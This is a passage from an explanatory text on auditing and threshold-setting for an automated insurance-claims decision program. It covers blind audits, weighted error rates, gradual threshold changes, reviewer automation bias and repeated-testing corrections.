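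The auditors should not see the program's decision, because it could influence theirs. If they notice only 80% of the errors, finding none in 300 audits puts the error rate below about 1.2%, instead of the 1% it would be if they noticed every error. The insurer can also mix unmarked audit cases into the normal queue. This gives handlers some easier claims and stops them from assuming that the program was uncertain about every claim they see.

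Auditing some bands more heavily gives more information about the riskier answers, but the insurer then has to weight the results. Suppose it audits 100 claims each from bands A, B and C and finds 1, 4 and 10 errors. The plain average is 5%. Weighting each rate by the number of claims in the band gives the correct figure:

(400 × 1% + 250 × 4% + 150 × 10%) / 800 = 3.6%

Auditing a random sample of all answered claims is still necessary, because targeted audits find problems only where someone thought to look. In the earlier example, the program was wrong on 10 of the 30 flat-roof claims it answered. A random audit of 300 answered claims would include about 11 of those 30 and find about 4 errors among them, which might be enough for someone to notice the pattern.

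### Changing the threshold after launch

Before launch, the insurer can run the program silently while staff decide every claim, which provides labels for all five bands. After launch, the insurer gets new labels only for claims below the threshold.

The insurer can therefore tell when the threshold is too strict. If the program sends band C to staff, the insurer can see that it would have been right on 90% of those claims. A threshold that is too low can't be detected this way, because once the program answers band D, nobody records its mistakes there. To avoid this, the insurer can lower the threshold gradually, for example by letting the program answer a random half of band D while staff decide the other half. The insurer can then use the reviewed half to check whether the error rate is changing.

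The insurer can use reviewers' decisions to measure the program's error rate only if those decisions are independent of the program's answers. The program is wrong on 20 of the 100 claims in band D. If reviewers see its answers and accept a third of its mistakes, the insurer will count only about 13 errors. At £15 per review and £100 per error, review is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 15%. Automation bias among reviewers would therefore lead the insurer to stop reviewing band D, although the program's true error rate there is 20%.

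It makes sense to raise the threshold quickly and lower it slowly. If an audit finds unexpectedly many errors, the insurer can send more claims to staff the same day, although this adds reviews and lengthens the queue. Before lowering the threshold, it should certify the new value on a fresh sample that includes audited answers as well as reviewed claims. Filcik also stresses that scores need calibration on representative documents, and rejected cases alone are not representative.

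Repeated checks need the same correction as tests of several thresholds. An insurer that certifies a threshold every quarter and wants at most a 5% chance of a false pass over the year can allow a 1.25% chance at each check. The earlier result of 29 errors in 800 answers would then fail to certify the 5% cap on the error rate, because its p-value of about 4% is above 1.25%.

Every change also alters the reviewers' work. If the insurer raises the threshold and adds band C to the queue, handlers get more claims but a smaller share of hard ones. The insurer should then measure the handlers' error rate again before using it to decide which claims they receive.
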